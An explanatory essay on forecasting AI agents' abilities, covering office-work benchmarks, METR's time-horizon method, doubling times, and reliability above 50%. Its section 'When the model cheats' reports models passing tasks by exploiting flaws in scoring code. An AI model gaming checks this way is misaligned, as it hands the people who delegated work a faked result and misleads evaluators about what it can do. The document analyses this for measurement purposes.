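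OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of office work. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026), experts wrote 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%.

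More recently, Mercor scored five models between 78.6% and 86.0% on the public GDPval tasks. These scores don't extend OpenAI's series, because OpenAI didn't run the test. Artificial Analysis publishes a relative score based on comparisons between models. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports 1861 for Claude Opus 5 on that scale, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. This rating shows which model is ahead, but forecasters can't convert it into a success rate.

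GDPval also gets easier as it ages. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of its tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

### Operating a computer

OSWorld 2.0 tests a narrower skill, working with ordinary programs on a desktop. The original OSWorld had 369 tasks, each with its own script to check the result. MindStudio, a vendor of agent software, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the new version, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes on tasks that had taken Sol 75 minutes.

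A score on a test like this can measure either how much of each task an agent completes on average or how many tasks it completes in full. Suppose one agent finishes seven out of ten tasks and makes no progress on the other three, while another completes 70% of the steps in every task but finishes none. With partial credit, both score 70%. If only full completion counts, the first still scores 70%, but the second scores zero, and its user has to finish all ten tasks. For APEX-Agents, Mercor publishes both the average share of criteria an agent meets and the share of tasks on which it meets them all.

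An average with partial credit can never be lower than the share of tasks completed in full, so 72.6% is an upper limit on the share Astra finished. A forecast about delegation should start from a figure for full completion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model "state-of-the-art on computer use", but this can't replace that figure, because it compares Astra with other models and could be true of an agent that fails most of the time.

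### Why the same model can score 8% and 85%

Different models lead different tests, but that isn't the main reason for the spread. Two models have results on both the Remote Labor Index and GDPval:

| Model | Remote Labor Index, from Scale Labs | Public GDPval tasks, from Mercor | Mercor's extended GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 78.6% | 65.3% |

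Which model ranks higher depends on the test. Fable 5 completes almost twice as many freelance projects but does worse on the public GDPval tasks.

Length probably doesn't explain why agents do worse on the freelance projects than on GDPval, although the projects take people about four times as long on average. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, agents did no worse on the long ones. In coding, by contrast, longer tasks tend to be harder for AI. APEX-Agents tasks are also much shorter than GDPval tasks, yet in February the best score on them was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval.

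The type of output seems to matter more. Most GDPval tasks end in a document or a spreadsheet, whereas the Remote Labor Index favours projects that judges can look at or listen to. AI models are generally weaker with images, sound and 3D objects than with text. They also have worse tools for this work, because popular design programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux computers the agents use.

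The benchmarks also differ in how much searching the agent has to do. GDPval gives it the relevant files and little else. APEX-Agents and ShellBench mix the relevant files with others, some of them out of date. In ShellBench, dropping the criteria about sources and stale information raises GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.5% to 74.7%. AutomationBench has business workflows with misleading records and company rules to follow, and MindStudio reports that the same model scores only 41.4% on it.

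People who write benchmarks have good reason to make them hard, because a test that every model passes can't measure progress. Mercor's team used AI models to make APEX-Agents tasks more difficult, and its extension of GDPval lowered the scores of all five models it lists by between 13 and 27 percentage points. A score of 60% therefore means that agents can do 60% of a set of tasks chosen partly for their difficulty, not 60% of office work.

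The harness also affects how often agents succeed. GPT-6.1 Sol passes 64.7% of ShellBench attempts in the Hermes harness and 53.2% in Claude Code. Brand and Burnham suspected that the early APEX-Agents results were too low because the harness gave models 79 unfamiliar tools, and that the models would have done better writing ordinary code.

A forecast about agents that book appointments should therefore start from something like ShellBench, and one about freelance animation should start from the Remote Labor Index. An average of the two results would not show how often agents complete either kind of work.

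### Useful at tasks without replacing a job

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents or GDPval might not show that agents can do anyone's job. In all three, the agent works alone from one fixed set of instructions and hands in a result. Somebody has already decided what needs doing, collected the materials and written a clear brief. An employee has to find out what the client wants, ask questions, respond to feedback and keep the company's goals in mind.

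For example, an agent that writes perfect quotes for medical equipment would save an account manager a lot of time. But somebody would still have to do the parts of the job that the test leaves out, such as noticing that a hospital is ready to buy, remembering that it was promised a discount last year, and realising that the order doesn't include the parts it will need.

Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to change jobs rather than eliminate them. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents. Rising scores would still be evidence that agents are useful. The argument is about whether an agent could take over a whole job, and it doesn't settle whether a company with good agents would need as many account managers.

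It is weaker for freelance work. A freelancer's job is often a self-contained project with a written brief, as Brand and Burnham acknowledge, so an agent that could complete every project in the Remote Labor Index would compete directly with freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably need general abilities much like a person's, and could then learn new jobs as they appeared. But their index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and they accept that an agent with a perfect score might still be worse than people at those.

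The disagreement depends on whether finding out what to do is harder for agents than doing it. Tests that give agents complete briefs can't settle that. APEX-Agents 1.1 offers a little evidence, because some of its tasks require agents to piece together what they need from messy communications. Mercor found that a model would sometimes do this in one run and not look for the missing information in another. That supports Brand and Burnham's caution, but it also suggests that agents already have part of this ability and don't yet use it consistently.

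## Extrapolating the length of task that agents can complete

Success rates are awkward to extrapolate because they can't rise above 100%. If an agent gained 40 percentage points on a benchmark this year and now passes 80% of it, it can't gain another 40 next year, however much it improves. METR avoids this problem by measuring the length of tasks agents can complete, which has no upper limit. Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model is estimated to complete half the time. For GPT-4, released in 2023, this was about four minutes. For GPT-6 Astra, it is about a working week, according to press reports from November 2026.

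### From human timings to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

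The method has five steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. (A geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does.) If there are no usable timings, METR estimates the length.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Kwa and colleagues used about eight attempts, and METR now uses six.
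3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.
5. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 3 is a logistic curve, with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

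Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly 50%. The average β in the original study was roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon should do about this well:

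| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The model fails nearly a quarter of half-hour tasks, so people who need dependable results have to look at much shorter horizons.

An agent's "time horizon" measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work without help. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and got mixed results on the rest.

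### From four minutes to a working week

Most of the figures in this table up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January 2026. The figures for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
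| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The estimate for a given model can change over time. METR first gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes, then raised it to 3 hours 34 minutes in January. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the estimates for recent models by up to a quarter, and by April Lee was reporting about three hours.

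The January revision also made the trend steeper. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time for models released since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, even though METR added no new models. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

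Even the larger set soon became too easy. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR responded to the problem on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

METR's update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Information first reported the main figures. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays them as a horizon of about one working week for recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

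Models did much worse at tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Calculating a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, a forecaster can calculate when it will reach any given length:

date = start date + log₂(target ÷ current horizon) × doubling time

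Kwa and colleagues used a target of 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Reaching it from Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of 16 hours requires a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. How long that takes depends on which of METR's January doubling times a forecaster uses. The last row of the table instead starts from the November figures, counting a working week as 40 hours, which leaves only 2.1 doublings.

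| Starting point | Doubling time | Months needed | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 89 days (models since 2024) | 10 | January 2027 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 131 days (models since 2023) | 15 | June 2027 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 196 days (models since 2019) | 22 | January 2028 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | 7 | April 2027 |

All four dates are earlier than the range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 that Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025.

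The last row starts in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, because METR fits its line to release dates. Starting from the update's publication in November would make the forecast more than two months too late. April 2027 is therefore an estimate of when a company will release such a model, and METR might need months more to test it. The model would still fail about half of the month-long tasks.

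The November figure of a working week is a rough test of the older doubling times. Starting from 16 hours, six months of growth gives 66 hours at a doubling time of 89 days, 42 hours at 131 days and 31 hours at 196 days. The November figure is closest to the 131-day result. But METR changed the tasks in between, and 16 hours was a minimum for Mythos Preview. If its actual horizon was 25 hours, growth since then has been slower than even the 196-day rate.

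### How far off the current horizon could be

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model completes and plenty that it fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The point estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee points out that nobody could tell whether this was real acceleration or a statistical accident. The longer tasks in the November update should help reduce this uncertainty.

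They don't solve the problem of timing people, which gets harder as tasks get longer. Paying several professionals to spend a week each on one task is expensive, and some of them will fail. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take at least eight hours, and relied on estimates for the rest.

Because METR's estimates of task length contain random errors, the tasks with the longest estimates will include a disproportionate number whose lengths are overestimated. A model that passes them then appears to handle longer tasks than it can. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

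METR also introduces an error in the opposite direction by averaging only the successful human attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is if many people gave up or got it wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, finds that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long, or all too short, by the typical difference between people, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

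This affects the forecast date less than it affects the horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by a little over four months at the November rate. METR's 30% correction shifts it by about two months. Even if the horizon is ten times too long, the date moves by only a year, provided that the doubling time is right. ErnestScribbler's variations all changed the doubling time by less than 10%, because an error that affects every model equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

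An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by using stronger people for its harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this. If so, those people would have finished faster than the others would have, and METR would have underestimated the length of its longest tasks and the progress of recent models.

What counts as a "working month" task also depends on whose time is measured. When METR tried the method on changes to its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. METR therefore compares a model with a two-hour horizon to a new hire or freelancer who has two hours, rather than to someone who already knows the project. A task that takes a contractor a working month (167 hours) might take a maintainer only 9 to 33 hours.

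### When the model cheats

A model can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by finding a flaw in the scoring code. METR searches for such attempts automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones. How METR scores these attempts can affect its estimate more than all the errors in human timing. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. METR didn't regard these figures as robust. The lowest and highest differ by more than four and a half doublings, or over 16 months of progress at the November rate.

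Counting a cheating attempt as a success is hard to defend, because the task wasn't done. Whether to count it as a failure depends on the purpose. A researcher assessing how dangerous a model could be might object that a model that cheats on a task may still be able to do it honestly, so 11 hours could badly understate its abilities. But a person who delegates a job and gets back a faked result doesn't have the work they asked for, even if the model could have done it. A forecast about delegation should therefore use the lower figure of 11 hours.

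### Choosing the doubling time

METR's three January doubling times differ because they cover different periods. The longest period has the most data and is the least affected by a few unusual models. However, its early models include GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds and couldn't usefully act as an agent. Models since 2024 are more like today's, but there are few of them, and a forecaster who picks the steepest recent stretch may mistake chance variation for a faster trend.

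The doubling time matters most for distant targets. Going from tasks that take a 40-hour week to tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours, requires 5.6 doublings. That would take 16 months with a doubling time of 89 days and 36 months with one of 196 days. Going from a week to a working month would take 6 months at the shorter doubling time and 13 at the longer.

The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, seems the best starting point for near-term forecasts. It comes from the hardest tasks and the newest models, and it falls between the two faster January figures. The 196-day doubling time is still worth including as a slow case because progress could return to its older pace.

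Other methods and datasets give quite different rates. *BRIDGE* (2026) infers how long tasks take people from how well models do on them, without collecting new human timings, and estimates a doubling time of about six months. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) uses workers' ratings of AI output on tasks from across the labour market and estimates 2.7 months. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspected that the time estimates for the easier SWE-bench problems were too low, which would make progress look faster than it was.

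Some of these differences come from the logistic curve. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on two-hour tasks from 50% to 60%. With a β of 0.6, its horizon grows by about 0.7 doublings, to a little over three hours. If task length hardly affects success and β is only 0.2, the same improvement adds two doublings, so the horizon grows to eight hours and the doubling time is a third as long.

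This is probably why *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* treats the change in success rates as its preferred measure of progress and the doubling time as secondary. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. If a benchmark's long tasks are barely harder than its short ones, a short doubling time is weak evidence of when agents will manage month-long projects.

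### Extending the trend beyond software

METR chose tasks that had clear instructions and that a computer could score. This makes the tests fair and repeatable but leaves out most of the work people might want to delegate. METR acknowledges this, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The length of task that models can complete can differ greatly between types of task. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* estimates that by mid-2024 leading models succeeded 60% of the time on labour-market tasks that take people about an hour and a half. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a 50% horizon of under ten minutes on METR's tasks. A forecaster who applied METR's horizon to ordinary text-based office tasks would have badly underestimated what models could do.

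METR defends its trend mainly by arguing that agents' rate of improvement varies less across kinds of work than their level of performance does. It found similar exponential growth in other domains. Kwa and colleagues also scored many of their tasks for "messiness", such as having limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. If this holds generally, software can be a useful guide to other work, where agents would reach the same horizon a predictable number of doublings later.

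The trend may not hold generally, because all of those tasks, messy or not, were scored automatically. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Companies can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This is much harder when only an expert can recognise a good result, or when it takes months to find out whether an idea worked.

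METR's November results on judgement fit this explanation, but they can't provide a trend for such work. If no AI-designed evaluation is useful, the success rate is zero, which doesn't measure how close the models came to succeeding. The 3.6-month doubling time isn't enough to forecast when agents will be good at choosing research projects. That would require a test on which current models sometimes succeed, and results from at least two generations of models.

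Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents' horizons on real work inside AI companies are far shorter than the ones METR measures and are growing more slowly. If he is right about the growth, agents will reach each task length on real work later than METR's trend implies, and the delay will be greater for longer tasks.

### Could the doublings speed up?

The calculations so far assume that every doubling takes equally long. The main reason to expect later doublings to be faster is that AI models increasingly help to build their successors. A better model speeds up research, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research further.

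The strongest evidence that this has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Their evidence included Anthropic's internal test scores, which began to rise about twice as steeply around October 2025.

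Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. METR ruled out extra computing power, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is a one-time gain.

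METR's public series doesn't clearly show task length doubling faster during 2026. The doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days in January and was reported as about 110 days in November. The comparison is weak because the tasks changed, but continuing acceleration should have shortened the doubling time. The faster growth since 2024 could instead reflect a one-time speedup when companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

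METR's defence of a steady exponential is out of date because it uses data that ended in March 2025, before the speed-up at Anthropic. An exponential curve fitted those data much better than a hyperbolic one, whose growth rate keeps rising.

Forecasters who expect AI to accelerate research have to avoid counting the effect twice. If Anthropic's progress sped up in October 2025, the 3.6-month doubling time already reflects some of that speed-up, because it is based partly on models Anthropic has released since then. Halving the doubling time on the grounds that AI research is now twice as fast would count much of the speed-up again. A shorter doubling time is justified only if progress accelerates further.

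### Could they slow down?

One reason to expect a slowdown is that some sources of growth can run out. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training computation increases it fifty-fold without a larger budget, but can then only double it once more this way. Further growth has to come from better methods or from more computing power, which costs money and takes time to build.

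Longer tasks may also be harder to train on. An agent can attempt a ten-minute programming problem thousands of times and get immediate feedback on each attempt. On a month-long project, it would get far less feedback, and it would be harder to tell which of its many decisions had caused a failure. This might not matter if a month of work requires mostly the same skills as a week of work. People who can manage a one-week project can often manage a longer one by planning it in stages and checking their progress. We don't yet know whether agents can do the same, so later doublings in task length could be either easier or harder than earlier ones.

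METR replies that it has seen no sign of growth slowing. That is a good reason not to assume a slowdown has begun, but it doesn't rule one out, since a curve that will eventually level off looks exponential at first. METR also warns against fitting such a curve to the early part alone, because tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The horizon data alone therefore can't show when growth will slow, so anyone who predicts a slowdown in a particular year also needs evidence about money, chips or training methods.

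The shape of the trend hardly matters for near targets. The table below starts from a task length of 40 hours in September 2026, with a first doubling of 3.6 months. It shows three scenarios, in which each later doubling takes the same time as the one before, 10% less, or 10% more, where 10% is an invented figure.

| Each doubling takes | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
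| 10% less time than the last | April 2027 | January 2028 |
| The same time | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 10% more time than the last | April 2027 | October 2028 |

For tasks that take a working month, the three dates fall within about three weeks of one another, so errors in the current horizon matter much more than the shape of the curve. For tasks that take a working year, the dates are nine months apart, and for longer tasks the shape matters even more. If every doubling took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after three years, in September 2029. The formula must therefore stop holding before then, even if the acceleration is real.

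## Estimating when success becomes reliable

If METR's trend continues, an agent with a 50% time horizon of a working month will arrive around April 2027. Few people would delegate a month of work with a 50% chance of failure, so a forecast about reliable delegation also has to estimate how much later agents will succeed on the same work 80% or 99% of the time. Researchers have reasonable data on the 50% level, weaker data on 80% and almost none on 99%, so forecasts for higher success rates depend more on assumptions about why agents fail.

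### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has to get every step of a task right. If its chance of getting one step right is p, its chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would do this well:

| Steps in the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 200 | 13% |

An agent can therefore look almost perfect in a short demonstration and still fail half of its longer jobs. To have a 99% chance of completing 69 steps, it could average at most one mistake in about 6,900 steps.

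The formula assumes that all steps are equally risky, that mistakes are independent and that the agent can't repair them. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because an agent that chooses a fully booked restaurant finds out on the booking page and goes back to its list. If an agent caught and fixed half of its mistakes, it could manage about 138 steps before its success rate fell to 50%. But the agent gets no warning of some mistakes, such as booking the wrong branch.

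### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results. Steps are hard to define, so he used human working time instead, and assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need. Its success rate is then

p = 0.5^(t / h)

where t is the time a person needs and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

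If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate p is h × ln(p) / ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) divides the horizon by about ten.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one fewer parameter. The best AI model in those data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about four. Ord's curve gives a ratio of about three, and the difference is within the margin of error.

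People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and over 20% of those that took 12 hours, whereas a constant failure rate would give about 6% at 12 hours. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. He also points out that the data combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person failed at a constant rate.

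Long tasks might also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the number of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task like a chess opponent with a rating, and argues that this explains the data about as well as the number of steps does. In the model's simplest form, the success rate is h / (h + t), where t is the task's duration and h is the 50% horizon, the duration at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is then 1/4 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it.

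Dividing a delegated job into short pieces and checking each one should help a great deal if agents fail because small errors accumulate. But if they fail because long jobs tend to include something they can't do, checking will only reveal the failure sooner.

### What happens above 80%

Claude Opus 4.5 was a harder test for Ord's model. On its older set of 170 tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of just 27 minutes. The ratio is about 11, and Ord's model would have put the 80% horizon at an hour and a half. METR's logistic curve can match any ratio because its steepness, β, can vary. Here is what the two curves imply for the same agent at higher success rates:

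| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

Neither 99% figure is a measurement. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row on tasks of one length. METR makes about six attempts at each task, and its tasks range from seconds to days. A few faulty tasks would also distort the estimate, because no agent can reach 99% if the scoring code is wrong for one task in fifty. By the last row, the logistic curve no longer describes anything real, because no delegated task takes a person a tenth of a second.

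Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes later analyses that used a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. They found a falling rate, and in February 2026 Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail in any given minute the further they get. Under the range of curves reported for leading models, Opus 4.5 would have a 99% horizon between 15 seconds and two and a half minutes.

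Zhao objects that a horizon curve can't show that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. An agent with a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the rest would have an overall 50% horizon of 2 hours 36 minutes and an 80% horizon of 38 minutes. The ratio is about four, even though the agent's failure rate never changes during any task. The hard tasks lower its success rate at short lengths, and the easy ones raise it at long lengths.

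This also makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which the 80% horizon changes about tenfold depending on whether it describes a task of typical difficulty for its length or the average over all tasks of that length. Someone delegating an unfamiliar task should use the average, since they don't know whether it is one of the hard ones.

### From a ratio to a delay

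A ratio between horizons can be converted into a delay:

delay = log₂(50% horizon ÷ horizon at the higher rate) × doubling time

The table uses a doubling time of four months. The middle column uses METR's average β of 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Delay with a constant failure rate | Delay with METR's average β | Delay with Opus 4.5's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
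| 80% | 6.5 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| 99% | 24 months | 31 months | 45 months |

With METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, all of these delays are a tenth shorter. The 80% horizon would then reach a working month between October 2027 and April 2028, compared with April 2027 for the 50% horizon. When Ord made the same calculation in 2025, horizons were doubling every seven months, so he estimated the delay for the 99% horizon at about four years.

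The delay between 50% and 80% reliability stays the same only if the ratio between the two time horizons does. Kwa and colleagues found almost identical doubling times for the two horizons, 212 days at 50% and 213 at 80%, which gives some support for a constant ratio. But the ratio varies a lot between models. Zhao's fits to METR's older data imply ratios of about 3.7 for o3 and 3.5 for GPT-5, far below the 11 for Opus 4.5.

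Some of that variation is probably noise. The estimate of a strong model's 50% horizon depends on a few very long tasks, and an overestimate makes the ratio too large. Nine months is a reasonable central estimate for the 80% delay, with the other two columns as a range. For 99%, giving the whole range of two to four years is better than picking a number from the middle.

### Do agents fail at random?

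Repeated attempts at the same task give better evidence than the shape of a curve. GPT-6 Astra passes 62.5% of single attempts on ShellBench. If every task were equally hard for it and each attempt were independent, it would pass all three attempts on 24% of tasks (0.625³) and at least one of three on 95%. Koc and colleagues report that it passes all three on 48.8% and at least one on 75.1%.

Astra's failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks. The three reported rates imply this breakdown:

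| Result of three attempts | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| All three pass | 49% |
| Two pass | 15% |
| One passes | 11% |
| None passes | 25% |

This shows that one success rate can't describe all the tasks, but it is compatible with the idea that errors build up over many steps. An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task would pass three out of three attempts about half the time, so three passes don't prove that the task is safe to hand over.

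In this breakdown, a retry succeeds only about 23% of the time after a failed attempt at the same task, compared with about 86% after a successful one. Making three attempts costs three times as much as making one and raises the share of tasks completed at least once by 13 percentage points, provided somebody can recognise the good result and the failed attempts did no damage. Taking a majority vote hardly helps, because at least two of the three attempts succeed on only 64% of tasks.

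Retries help on the quarter of tasks where results vary. When an agent fails every time, it makes more sense to change the instructions, the harness or the model. For example, an agent that keeps leaving out its sources may need one more sentence in its instructions.

Two set-ups with similar single-attempt rates can also differ in how consistent they are:

| Model and harness | Single-attempt success rate | All-three success rate |
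|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon in Pi | 54.6% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon in Claude Code | 54.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi | 61.0% | 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code | 63.0% | 44.7% |

Fable 5.2 passes more attempts in Claude Code, but in Pi it completes more tasks on all three attempts. Pi would therefore be the better choice for a recurring task that nobody checks. Some of the inconsistency may come from the AI judge, which sometimes changes its verdict on identical work, so the agents could be a little more consistent than these figures show.

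Failures are also concentrated in particular tasks in METR's data. An agent's attempts at a task all pass or all fail in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent, according to an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. This length is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and failure rates were constant, it would be four times shorter, because four one-hour attempts would be as risky as one four-hour task. If the task alone decided the result, the two lengths would be the same. If the horizon doubles every four months, the measured gap equals about five months of progress.

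Zhao uses the repeated attempts to test whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the result points to a failure rate that rises during a task. This could be because early mistakes cause later ones, but it could equally be because a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. METR's newer data don't settle the question, because the result for all ten leading models disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed completing.

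Zhao's work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao reports checking the proofs. Its negative conclusion is more secure, since mixing easy and hard tasks is a well-known problem in survival statistics. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to find out how the risk of failure changes within it. Until they do, forecasters shouldn't assume that this risk falls as a task goes on.

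### The Princeton study of reliability

A success rate can't distinguish a harmless formatting error from a deleted database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. The Princeton team borrowed ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether repeated attempts give the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost.
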